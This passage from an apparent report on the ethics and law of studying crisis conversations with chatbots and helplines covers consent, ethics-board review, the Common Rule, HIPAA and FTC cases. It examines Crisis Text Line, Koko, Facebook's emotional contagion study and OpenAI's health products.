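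Tim Reierson volunteered as a counselor in 2020 and 2021, and describes himself as "a human subject of study" because his own words may be among the shared data. He argues that the paper made a link to terms of service look like an acceptable way to handle consent, barely addressed minors, and overlooked the volunteers, who wrote half of each conversation. The paper also said that Crisis Text Line had considered creating a separate company to share data and decided against it, when such a company, Loris, had already been operating for months. The members of the ethics committee apparently did not know this.

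Crisis Text Line's new chief executive, Trujillo, maintains that the organisation never made money from personally identifiable information, was open about Loris, and gained nothing financially. Every texter gets a link to the privacy policy and can text DELETE to have their records removed. Volunteers had also accepted policies that disclosed research use. Since 2023 an ethics board has overseen the organisation's in-house research and outside projects. Trujillo also points out, correctly, that Loris did not exist during the pilot, but the promise against commercial use disappeared while the pilot was still running.

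In a separate response, *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) concede that the terms could have been simpler but defend the programme, chiefly because a university ethics board had to review each study, including whether its approach to consent was adequate. They also note that boards often do not count analysis of de-identified data as human subjects research. A board that takes this view may never examine consent, although their defence relies on it doing so. The journal rejected their argument that unpaid advisory roles needed no disclosure, and *Correction* (2024) amended the paper to disclose their ties.

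In an editorial the following month, *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025) accepted that a link to terms does not amount to informed consent and that probably nobody reads them. But he argued that consent is not always possible, and that an ethics board can weigh the risk of going without it. He thought the organisation's main mistake was to promise that companies would never get the data and then assume that people willing to help academics would also be willing to help a business. He treated Loris as a separate matter that does not undermine the research guidelines. Eysenbach was defending a paper from his own journal, so he is not a neutral judge.

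His distinction between the two uses is sound, and the academic programme was much more careful than the commercial one. He recommends independent ethics boards as the remedy, but Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist chaired the pilot's committee, which could review only what the organisation showed it. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, still allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason", which could permit another arrangement like the one with Loris.

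### What other helplines tell ethics boards

Two studies of chats from the Dutch suicide prevention service 113 justify using them differently. Ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026), who studied 71,148 chats in *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, state that people approve research use by taking part in a chat, because the terms and conditions provide for it. Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024), who used 253 chats in *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, instead state that national law and institutional rules did not require written consent. The second justification is more candid because it does not rely on an agreement that suicidal people may not know they gave.

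Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025) analyzed 6,618 chats for *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*. They explain that users' anonymity left "no opportunity" to obtain specific consent, although Lifeline tells everyone that it may use their data for research. This explanation is only partly convincing, because anonymity prevents researchers from finding people afterwards but doesn't prevent Lifeline from asking for consent in the chat window. The Dutch helpline 113 already requires people to complete a questionnaire before chatting. A better reason for not asking is that one more question might delay or put off someone who urgently needs a counselor.

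Both services rely on protection rather than consent. Their data stay on the helpline's own systems, and software does most of the analysis. People still read some chats. Eight Lifeline crisis supporters went through 200 transcripts to build a list of words that signal distress, and a researcher annotated another 100. The team also discussed the list with a group of people who had experience of crisis, which gave users' peers some say in the work.

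These justifications do not fully apply to chatbot companies. Someone who contacts a suicide helpline knows that a person will read the messages and that the service exists to help people in crisis. The woman who opened ChatGPT for a job application was not contacting a crisis service and did not know that a person would read her messages.

### Other ways of asking

Researchers have several alternatives to relying on terms of service, but each leaves some people out of the study. There is little evidence on which chatbot users would be left out, so the likely biases are partly inferred.

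Broad consent is agreement, given once, to a range of future studies whose details are not yet known. A company could seek it separately from its terms of service by asking users plainly whether researchers may study any conversation in which they seem to be in crisis. Pendse and colleagues suggest a related tool for emergencies, the psychiatric advance directive, in which people set out while they are well how others should treat them in a crisis. A directive could also include the question about research. People who distrust companies or psychiatry would probably refuse, as would many who can't imagine ever being suicidal. The people studied would then be mostly trusting users, who may also be more willing to take a chatbot's advice to call a helpline, so a study could make the advice look more effective than it is.

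Under an opt-out system, researchers may use a conversation unless the user objects. Few people change a default, so the sample stays nearly complete and the bias is usually small. Those who opt out are likely to be confident and privacy-conscious, or to have just read about a scandal. The ethical weakness is that researchers take silence as agreement, and a person in crisis is among the least likely to notice the setting. Crisis Text Line's DELETE command lets people opt out afterwards, but it can't recall anonymized data the organisation has already shared.

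Asking for consent again after the crisis respects the person most fully. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a medical precedent, a trial in which patients who lacked the capacity to consent could enter the first phase if they assented and a surrogate, someone entitled to decide for them, consented. To enter the later, randomized phase, they had to have recovered enough to consent for themselves. A chatbot company could similarly hold a conversation back from research and write to the user some weeks later to ask for consent.

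But many would not answer, and they would differ from those who did. Mazzer and colleagues cite a study in which 33% of chat users completed a survey after contacting a helpline, and warn that people with better outcomes may be more likely to respond. Suppose a chatbot made things worse for 200 of 1,000 people in crisis, and 10% of those 200 agreed to let researchers read their conversations, compared with 40% of the other 800. The researchers would have 340 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and would estimate the rate of harm at about 6% when it was 20%. Pellemans and colleagues used only chats from people who had filled in questionnaires both before and after, which would exclude anyone who broke off in distress.

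Data donation, in which users choose to give researchers their own chat history, provides the most specific consent. But it only reaches people who know about the study, still have their logs and can export them. People who feel a chatbot harmed them have a strong reason to donate, while those who got through a bad night and forgot about it have almost none. The Stanford-led study of 19 people's logs can therefore show how a conversation goes wrong but not how often. Donation probably collects too many bad outcomes, while a follow-up request for consent probably collects too few.

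Who asks for consent also matters. Eysenbach cites research from 12 European countries in which people distrusted commercial uses of their health data more than purely scientific ones, so more people would probably decline a request from OpenAI than the same request from a university.

### Children, the dead and people named in the chat

With minors, researchers normally ask for a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. Asking the parents of a child in crisis can seriously harm the child. Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin, told an audience in 2015 that a certain combination of words, including "Mormon", meant that a texter was wondering whether they were gay. A letter asking that texter's parents for permission would reveal the secret. Other young people write about abuse at home. Requiring parental permission would exclude these conversations, and the resulting studies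 would mostly describe children whose parents already know what they are going through.

Leaving parents out doesn't fully solve the problem either, because younger children may not understand what research is, and an anonymous service often can't tell a 12-year-old from an adult. Pisani and colleagues leave the protection of minors to ethics boards. A board could reasonably let a 16-year-old decide alone whether to join a low-risk study and refuse the same study for much younger children, but only if the researchers have some idea of users' ages.

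People who have died can neither consent nor withdraw. Relatives may find the logs on a phone or laptop and want researchers to have them, to spare another family. That wish deserves weight, and the relatives may be the only people who can explain what was happening outside the chat. But they can't simply stand in for the dead person, who may have told the chatbot things they wanted to keep from the family, or written about the family with anger. A careful researcher would ask whether the person left any sign of their wishes, and would avoid publishing passages they plainly meant to hide. Logs from families are also a skewed sample, because they come from people whose relatives could unlock the device and suspected the chatbot, and they include nobody who had a similar conversation and lived.

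Companies and helplines often do not know which of their users have died. boyd notes that emergency responders may not tell Crisis Text Line whether a texter survived the night. A follow-up request for consent could therefore reach a dead person's phone and be seen by a parent.

The woman's brother never opened an account or accepted any terms, yet the record may describe his drinking, his debts or something he did to her. She can agree to share her own story, but she can't consent for him, even if she donates the log months later with full understanding. Asking for his consent would mean telling him that she had been suicidal, which could hurt her far more than the study would, so in most cases consent can't protect him. Researchers can remove his name and leave out whatever their question does not require. If a study is about family conflict, they have to justify using what she wrote about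 him without his agreement.

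## When an ethics board must review the research

Researchers who cannot ask for consent, or who would do harm by asking, can apply to an ethics board for permission to go ahead without it. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Many studies of crisis conversations never go through this review. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, protects people in research that the federal government funds or regulates, and much of the work on chatbot logs falls outside it.

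### What the Common Rule covers

The rule applies only to research. As of June 2026, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Fixing a chatbot's bad reply to the woman probably doesn't count, but tallying such conversations for a journal article probably does. The rule also excludes journalism about particular people, and public health surveillance that a health authority conducts or authorizes, including tracking injuries from consumer products. A reporter could therefore write about a crisis conversation, and a health agency could track harm from chatbots, without going to a board.

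Research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person whom the researcher interacts with or whose life the researcher intervenes in to obtain information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, as most messages to a chatbot are. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could "readily" find out. The woman's brother may therefore be a human subject too.

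This test depends on what the researcher can find out, so the same log can be identifiable to one researcher and not to another. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that research on non-identifiable private information is still outside the rule, and says that advances in AI have again raised questions about the rule's protections.

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects only if a federal department conducts, supports or regulates it. A company that pays for a study of its own logs therefore usually has no federal duty to consult a board. Many universities have their own policy of sending all their research on people through the same review, whoever pays for it. States can also go further, and Maryland applies the Common Rule's requirements to research on people there regardless of who funds it.

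Some research that meets all these tests is still exempt. The exemption that matters most for chat logs covers what the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls secondary research, which is the secondary use of identifiable material. Researchers need no consent if the information is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that does not readily identify anyone, do not contact the people concerned and will not re-identify them. Two other grounds cover certain uses of health records and government data. The exemption extends to children, so a researcher who met its conditions could study a 14-year-old's crisis conversation without asking a parent.

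### When a board can waive consent

If the rule covers a study and no exemption applies, researchers need informed consent unless the board grants a waiver. Under section 46.116(f), the board must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they want to use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form;
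- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The regulation doesn't specify whose daily life. The University of Nebraska Medical Center, in its *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, uses the daily life of the average person in the general population. This is the safer reading for people in crisis. If a board used the subject's own life as its baseline, it could accept more risk for someone simply because their life was already going badly.

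Reading an old log does not affect the writer's state of mind at the time she wrote it. The main danger to her is that someone she knows learns what she wrote. A board might reasonably find minimal risk in a study where software counts conversations on a secure machine, but not in one where a dozen research assistants read her whole transcript at home.

Researchers sometimes misread the practicability condition. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia explains that they must show that the *research* would be impracticable without a waiver, not just that consent is hard to get. A study of how often chatbots make a crisis worse could meet this condition, because the people who agreed to take part might not be typical. A study of how a few conversations went wrong has a weaker case, since the researchers could work with people who agreed.

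The regulation also creates an odd incentive not to ask users for broad consent. If someone has refused broad consent to the storage and reuse of their identifiable information, a board cannot waive consent for that use. A company that asks could therefore put the identifiable conversations of everyone who refuses out of reach of later studies under the rule, while a waiver remains possible for all users if it never asks.

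### Groups with special protections

vLex's *Part 46. Protection of Human Subjects* lists three subparts that give extra protection to particular groups: one for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, one for prisoners, and one for children. None is specifically for people in mental health crises.

The closest provision is a general requirement for additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Its examples include people with impaired decision-making capacity. Many suicidal adults keep the capacity to decide and so may not fit that description, but the examples are introduced with "such as," so a board can still protect them. The larger weakness is that the requirement is one of the criteria for approving a study, so it doesn't protect people whose conversations a researcher studies under an exemption or outside the rule altogether.

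### One conversation, four researchers

Suppose four people study the woman's late-night conversation. In the table, all four are doing research, the company pays for its own study, and federal grants pay for the others.

| Who studies it | Is the woman a human subject? | Does a board have to review it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee using internal logs | Yes, by the rule's definition, because the company can link the log to her account | Usually no, because the rule does not cover the company |
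| A university researcher whom the company gives de-identified logs | No, if the researcher cannot readily identify her | No, though the university should confirm this |
| A university researcher to whom she donates her log | Yes, because the researcher deals with her directly | Yes, and the researcher normally needs her consent |
| A researcher using a public dataset | Possibly | Usually no, because an exemption applies if she is |

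The employee may have the woman's name, payment details and months of her other conversations, yet has the least outside oversight of the four. The company might conduct an internal review, but federal law seldom requires one.

The university researcher with the company's logs can consult 2008 federal guidance on coded data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else holds the key. HHS does not count work with such data as human subjects research if nobody collected the data specifically for the study by interacting with the people in it, and the researchers cannot readily identify those people, for example because they have agreed never to receive the key. HHS also recommends that institutions not leave it to researchers to decide whether their own work counts as human subjects research.

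This position depends on who the investigators are. HHS treats anyone who helps to analyze the data or write the paper as an investigator. If a company employee with access to user accounts became a co-author, that employee could identify the woman, and she would be a human subject. She would also be one if the university researcher came from her town and recognized her from the mention of her job and her brother. In either case, the study would need a board's review unless it qualified for an exemption.

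The researcher who asked the woman to donate her log has treated her best but faces the most paperwork. Removing her name afterwards doesn't avoid review, because the researcher got the log for this study by interacting with her. If she had died and her parents had donated the log, she would no longer be a human subject under the rule, though her parents might be if the researcher interviewed them.

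A researcher using a public dataset can rely on the exemption for publicly available information even if a person's name is still in the text. The regulation does not define "publicly available", and the exemption does not depend on who made the information public or whether the named person agreed. A careful university might still refuse to treat a leaked log as public.

### Public data and *Between Help and Harm*

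Researchers who use public chat data often state that their work needs no ethics review because the data is public and de-identified. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) make this argument in unusual detail in *Between Help and Harm*. They combined 12 datasets from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, into a collection of 239,606 user messages. They used 2,252 of these messages to test how well chatbots recognize and answer people in crisis. The sources included counseling transcripts, mental health forums and invented conversations.

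In their ethics statement, they explain that they recruited nobody, collected no new personal data and used only text that the original providers had de-identified or anonymized. They conclude that "under typical institutional policies" the study was not human subjects research and did not need board approval. They still treated all the text as sensitive, did not try to identify anyone, kept examples to the minimum they thought necessary, and put a content warning at the front.

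The conclusion is probably a correct reading of the US rule. However, most of the team worked in Spain and the United Kingdom, where the Common Rule would not normally apply to them, and the statement does not mention any board that confirmed their view. The team did have experience with the ethics of such data, since one member, Elvira Perez Vallejos, had worked on the earlier plan to study messages from the counseling service Kooth.

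The statement also combines two reasons that protect people in different ways. Using public data adds little to an exposure that has already happened, while de-identification should make it hard for a reader to work out who wrote the data. Neither means that the writers agreed to its use in research. Someone who posted in a support forum was looking for replies from other members and may have no idea that the post is now in a dataset on another website. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues relied on 12 sets of providers to have removed identifying details properly, and the paper prints some user messages word for word. If a real person wrote one of them, that person could recognize it.

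The risk from this study was still small, because the team used the messages to grade chatbots rather than to study the people who wrote them. An ethics board would probably have approved it after a short review. The review would have been useful mainly because someone would have had to check where each of the 12 datasets came from and whether any included transcripts released without the consent of the people in them.

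### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over company data and ethics boards came from an experiment on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, the company changed which posts 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds, showing some people fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. Kramer described the effect as about one fewer emotional word per thousand.

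Many people were angry to learn that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without telling them. The paper said users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy when they joined. Reporters then found that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself and Hancock had seen only results, with no data on identifiable people. But the paper credited all three authors with designing the research. In a published expression of concern, the journal's editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but warned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt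 out. Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had broken Maryland's research law.

Kramer defended the experiment by saying that Facebook cared about its own effect on users. The company wanted to test a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and the experiment found the opposite. Software counted the emotional words, so no researcher had to read anyone's posts. People could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages. Kramer apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused and conceded that the benefits of the research might not have justified that anxiety.

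The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues defended the study in *Nature*, arguing that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed without knowing the emotional effects, and that punishing a company for publishing what it learned would encourage others to experiment in secret. This is a strong point, and it applies to chatbots too, because a company that changes how its model answers suicidal users is trying something out on them whether or not it measures the result. But the argument supports publishing such work more than it supports skipping ethics review, which Facebook could have arranged voluntarily.

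### Koko's two experiments

Koko is a nonprofit that lets people in distress ask for and give support through messaging apps. It ran two experiments that led to similar arguments, this time about research on people who had come for help.

In its well-known experiment, Koko let volunteers use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft replies to people seeking support. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced it on Twitter in January 2023. According to the posts quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, humans supervised the AI, which helped with about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Creative Collaboration's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica article, gives the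 number of recipients as 4,000. Morris withdrew the feature, saying that it stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

Critics took that sentence to mean that people had not known at first, and objected that Koko had obtained neither informed consent nor an independent review. Morris replied that they had misunderstood, because the feature was opt-in and everyone knew about it while it was live. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless people knew about the feature in general but did not notice it in a particular message.

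If the Common Rule had covered this experiment, removing names would not have taken it outside the rule, because Koko changed the support people received. The rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions", but only if the participants are adults who agree beforehand and the researcher has no reason to think they will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. Koko also serves teenagers, and a board would probably have wanted to review the experiment.

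The other experiment received less attention but raises a harder question about the rules. In August and September 2022, software searched posts by people aged 18 to 25 on several social platforms for more than a thousand crisis-related words. It sent users whose posts matched to Koko, where they saw a privacy policy and terms of service saying that Koko could use their data for research. A chatbot then asked what they were struggling with. Koko randomly gave those who seemed at risk either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise that asked about their triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to, then turned their answers into a safety plan.

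In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, a study of 374 participants, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) reported that the group given the exercise felt less hopeless than the hotline group ten minutes later and was more than twice as likely to report using the resources it received. Morris co-wrote the paper, as did Jessica Schleider, a psychologist then at Stony Brook University.

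Stony Brook's ethics board determined that the university's part was "not human subjects research". Schleider explained that the university team had only analyzed de-identified results from a study that Koko's staff had already designed, and that nobody at the university had recruited participants or collected data. Cornell had relied on a similar division of labor in the Facebook case.

Morris argued that asking for separate consent at such a moment would have driven many people away from help, and that platforms otherwise do very little for these users. The design supports part of this defence because nobody got less than the usual help. The comparison group received what platforms usually offer, and the exercise also ended with hotline details.

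The study still drew severe criticism. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it "inexcusable" to try an unproven intervention this way on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute pointed out that Koko had collected demographic details that could help identify users, and that the study did not protect people if the exercise made them feel worse. The published follow-up lasted ten minutes, though Morris said Koko had also looked at longer-term effects.

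Whether the board was right depends on whether Koko's evaluation and the paper were separate projects or a single study. If they were separate, the university reused existing data and could reasonably call its share something other than human subjects research. If they were a single study, the data came from an intervention with people in crisis that was part of the study and run by one of its authors. The 2008 guidance on coded data would not exclude such a study from human subjects research. That guidance is only partly binding and concerns research that HHS supports, so the university may have complied either way. But 374 people whom software had flagged as possibly at risk took part in a randomized experiment, and no board appears to have reviewed the experiment itself.

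An earlier trial on Koko had evidently gone to an ethics board. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, two of them at Harvard, tested another way of getting Koko's users to contact crisis services. The trial's entry in Veeva's *Brief Online Help Seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* lists 39,450 participants and an ethics-board number, so ethics review was evidently feasible even for a very large trial on the platform.

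### Ethics review inside companies

After the 2014 dispute, Facebook set up an internal process that gave extra scrutiny to research on sensitive subjects or particular groups. Google DeepMind's researchers cite approval from the company's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee in papers on experiments with recruited volunteers. Companies can also use a university's board. OpenAI's trial with MIT had ethics-board approval, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that Harvard's board approved its study, which relied on software to classify ordinary users' messages.

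These examples show that ethics review of log studies is practical for a large AI company. But they mostly concern work that the companies meant to publish, and an internal team that reads crisis conversations to improve a product may never go through such a review.

An internal committee can also lack the independence that the Common Rule requires. The rule requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. No member may help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. A panel made up only of employees would not meet these requirements. It might still be useful, since employees know what the logs contain and which safeguards people ignore.

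### Recent US guidance and Canada's approach

US ethics boards have had little official help with chat logs. The 2008 guidance on coded data predates the current version of the rule and still cites its old section numbers. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, approved *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), but its papers do not represent official policy. OHRP, the government's research-protection office, held a workshop on the subject and summarized it in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024).

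Universities have started to write their own guidance. PRIM&R's *Big Data IRB Collaborative* describes how a group of institutions formed because guidance on AI and big data was missing. The group's tools include a worksheet for deciding whether the secondary use of data involves human subjects. In January 2026, Rutgers University released *AI in Human Subjects Research*, a guide to consent and board review for researchers who use AI in their studies. Such documents make decisions more consistent within a university, but they don't affect a company that never applies to a board.

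Canada treats whether a study needs board review and whether it needs consent as separate questions, which the US rule tends to merge. Its national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, applies to institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies. Researchers can skip review if they reuse information that never had identifiers attached. If the identifiers were removed later, the researchers need review but not consent. The policy exempts public material only where people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so research using a web page that anyone can open may still need review.

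Under the Canadian policy, the university researcher with the company's de-identified logs would have to submit the project to an ethics board. The board could ask whether removing the woman's name was enough when her town, her job and her brother were still in the text, and it could let the study proceed without anyone contacting her. The review takes researchers some time, but it means that people who do not need the data judge whether she is identifiable.

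## What health and privacy law requires

Health and privacy laws can restrict what a company does with the log of the woman's late-night conversation, even if no ethics board reviews the work and nobody calls it research. In the United States, legal protection depends more on who holds her words than on how private they are. If she told a nurse at a clinic that she planned to end her life, the federal health privacy law would protect the nurse's record, but it usually wouldn't apply if she typed the same sentence to ChatGPT.

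### When HIPAA covers a chatbot

The privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, apply to health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. They also apply to "business associates", companies that handle patients' information for one of these organizations. OpenAI is in neither group when it offers ChatGPT to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide for app developers that HIPAA probably doesn't cover health information in an ordinary consumer app, even if the information first came from a doctor. If the woman copied her clinic records into ChatGPT, HIPAA would protect the clinic's copy but probably not OpenAI's.

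HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes six imagined cases, in four of which the developer has no HIPAA duties. In one of those four, a doctor recommends the app, and in another, the app exchanges data with the doctor's records at the patient's request. A developer's duties depend mainly on whether a provider or health plan hired it to handle patients' information. HIPAA therefore wouldn't cover what the woman typed into ChatGPT even if her therapist had suggested trying it between appointments. It would protect her message if the clinic had paid a company to run a chatbot that messaged patients and filed their answers in their records. The clinic could also be liable if that company improperly disclosed the message, as HHS (2019) explains.

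Even then, people other than the nurse could read her words. A clinic doesn't need patients' permission to use their information for treatment, billing and its own operations, which include improving the quality of care. Its staff could therefore read her conversation to improve their own chatbot, much as OpenAI's contractors read ChatGPT conversations. But the clinic would have to limit access to people who needed it for their work, and it could face federal penalties if it didn't. For research, it would normally need the patient's written authorization or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. It may also release records after removing identifying details by an approved method, or disclose identifiable records to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

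OpenAI accepts HIPAA duties for some customers. Its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) bars customers from using the company's services with patients' information unless they have signed a business associate agreement. Free, Plus, Pro and Business accounts do not qualify, and customers under the agreement may not create accounts on OpenAI's services directly for patients. A clinic that wanted to offer its suicidal patients a chatbot built on OpenAI's models would therefore have to build one through the company's programming interface or buy one from a firm that had done so.

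OpenAI does not log these customers' conversations for human review. Its software may still screen the conversations for safety, and OpenAI may keep the resulting categories, dates and confidence scores indefinitely, but not the conversation or a summary of it. A suicidal patient using such a chatbot would have far more privacy from OpenAI than on an ordinary ChatGPT account. But OpenAI's safety researchers would learn much less, because they can't determine from a confidence score whether the chatbot gave a dangerous answer. The clinic could investigate that if it had kept the conversation, but it would have only its own patients' conversations to study.

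### Health products in late 2026

Chatbot companies have moved further into health care, but HIPAA still does not cover most chatbot conversations. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later. Both let users connect their medical records to a chatbot. According to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), OpenAI did not describe ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant but kept health conversations out of model training by default.

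OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Among early testers, over 70% of health conversations took place outside the separate health section, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI began offering the redesigned version to US adults on July 23.

The redesign also changed which conversations OpenAI keeps out of training. OpenAI now excludes any conversation that uses connected records, whatever setting the user has chosen. Other conversations about health follow the user's training setting, which appears to be on by default. As a result, a question about cholesterol that draws on a connected lab result gets more protection than a message about suicide from someone who has connected no records. The exclusion covers only training and advertising, so it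 does not rule out safety monitoring or human review.

Privacy groups objected to the January launch of ChatGPT Health. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes its senior counsel, Sara Geoghegan, who warned that medical records lose their HIPAA protection when shared with ChatGPT and that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. In Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the United States has no general-purpose privacy law. OpenAI could fairly reply that people choose to connect their records and can disconnect them. OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days, but data already in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

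OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to health organizations. In September, Broderick reported that these organizations would be able to link ChatGPT to patient records (*OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, 2026). In November, OpenAI added agents that work across healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). What the woman told the nurse could therefore reach an OpenAI model too, but through a provider bound by HIPAA. One of the HHS scenarios describes almost this situation, in which a developer offers one version of an app for a health plan and another directly to consumers. HIPAA applies to the health plan version, but not to the consumer version as long as the developer keeps the data separate.

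### The Federal Trade Commission

Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the agency finalized an order against BetterHelp, an online counseling service. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep health data private but gave people's email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million, stop sharing health data for advertising, and limit how long it kept personal information. It also had to get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain outside parties for any purpose.

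In 2024, the mental health company Cerebral agreed to a proposed order that required it to pay more than $7 million. The FTC said Cerebral had passed sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. It had also sent more than 6,000 patients postcards that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. The order required Cerebral to delete most data it did not use for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless the person agreed to let it keep the data.

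A similar deletion requirement would make it hard for a chatbot company to keep old crisis conversations in case researchers wanted them later. But these orders bind only BetterHelp and Cerebral, and the misconduct involved advertising rather than research. A company that openly reserves the right to use conversations for research is harder to accuse of deception than one that promised not to, so companies have a reason to promise little. Vague terms aren't a complete defense, however. In its complaint against Cerebral, the FTC objected that the company had buried disclaimers about data sharing in dense privacy policies.

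Geoghegan told The Record that ChatGPT is bound only by its own "disclosures and promises". That is roughly true under federal law, but the FTC can punish a company for breaking those promises. The agency has also warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data can be unfair or deceptive. Its authority generally does not extend to genuine nonprofits, so it might have been unable to enforce Crisis Text Line's promise not to allow commercial use of its data, although it could have investigated the for-profit Loris.

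The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires makers of most health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when anyone obtains, or the company itself shares, their identifiable health information without their permission. ChatGPT's feature for connecting medical records looks much like the health records the rule was written for, but it is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary ChatGPT conversation about suicide.

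In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied its breach notification rule to health apps, ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices* reports. Apps still have duties under the rule because a 2024 revision had already written the statement's position into it, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*. The FTC is also still bringing health privacy cases. In July it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers over claims that the company had illegally shared patients' health data with advertisers, Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*. California and Utah joined the suit, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Hims & Hers called the claims baseless.

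### State laws and inferred health data

Some states protect health information whether a clinic or a technology company holds it. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Washington's My Health My Data Act may apply when patients give medical information to AI tools outside HIPAA. Most companies have had to comply with the act since March 2024. It covers information that a company can reasonably link to a person and that identifies their physical or mental health, including conclusions that software draws from other data. If a program labeled the woman's account "possible suicidal intent" because of her late-night messages about being a burden, the label would be health data even if she had never mentioned suicide.

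A company needs her consent to collect this data for a stated purpose, unless it needs the data to provide a product or service she requested. Replying to her message fits that exception, but training the next model on her words or giving them to a university probably does not. Under the act, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. If a court applied this rule strictly, OpenAI's privacy policy would not permit much secondary use of crisis conversations from Washington. How courts will apply the act to chatbot logs is still uncertain.

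The act exempts information used in public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if an ethics board or similar independent body approves and oversees the work. A company therefore has a legal reason to send a study of Washington users to a board even when the Common Rule does not require it. An internal study that nobody plans to publish would probably not qualify. The state attorney general can enforce the act, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

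Under California's medical confidentiality law, an app marketed as providing mental health services has counted as a health care provider since 2023. This could cover a chatbot advertised as a therapist, but probably not a general-purpose one like ChatGPT. Someone who confides in a therapy chatbot may therefore get stronger protection than someone who has the same conversation with ChatGPT.

### Laws that require chatbots to detect suicide risk

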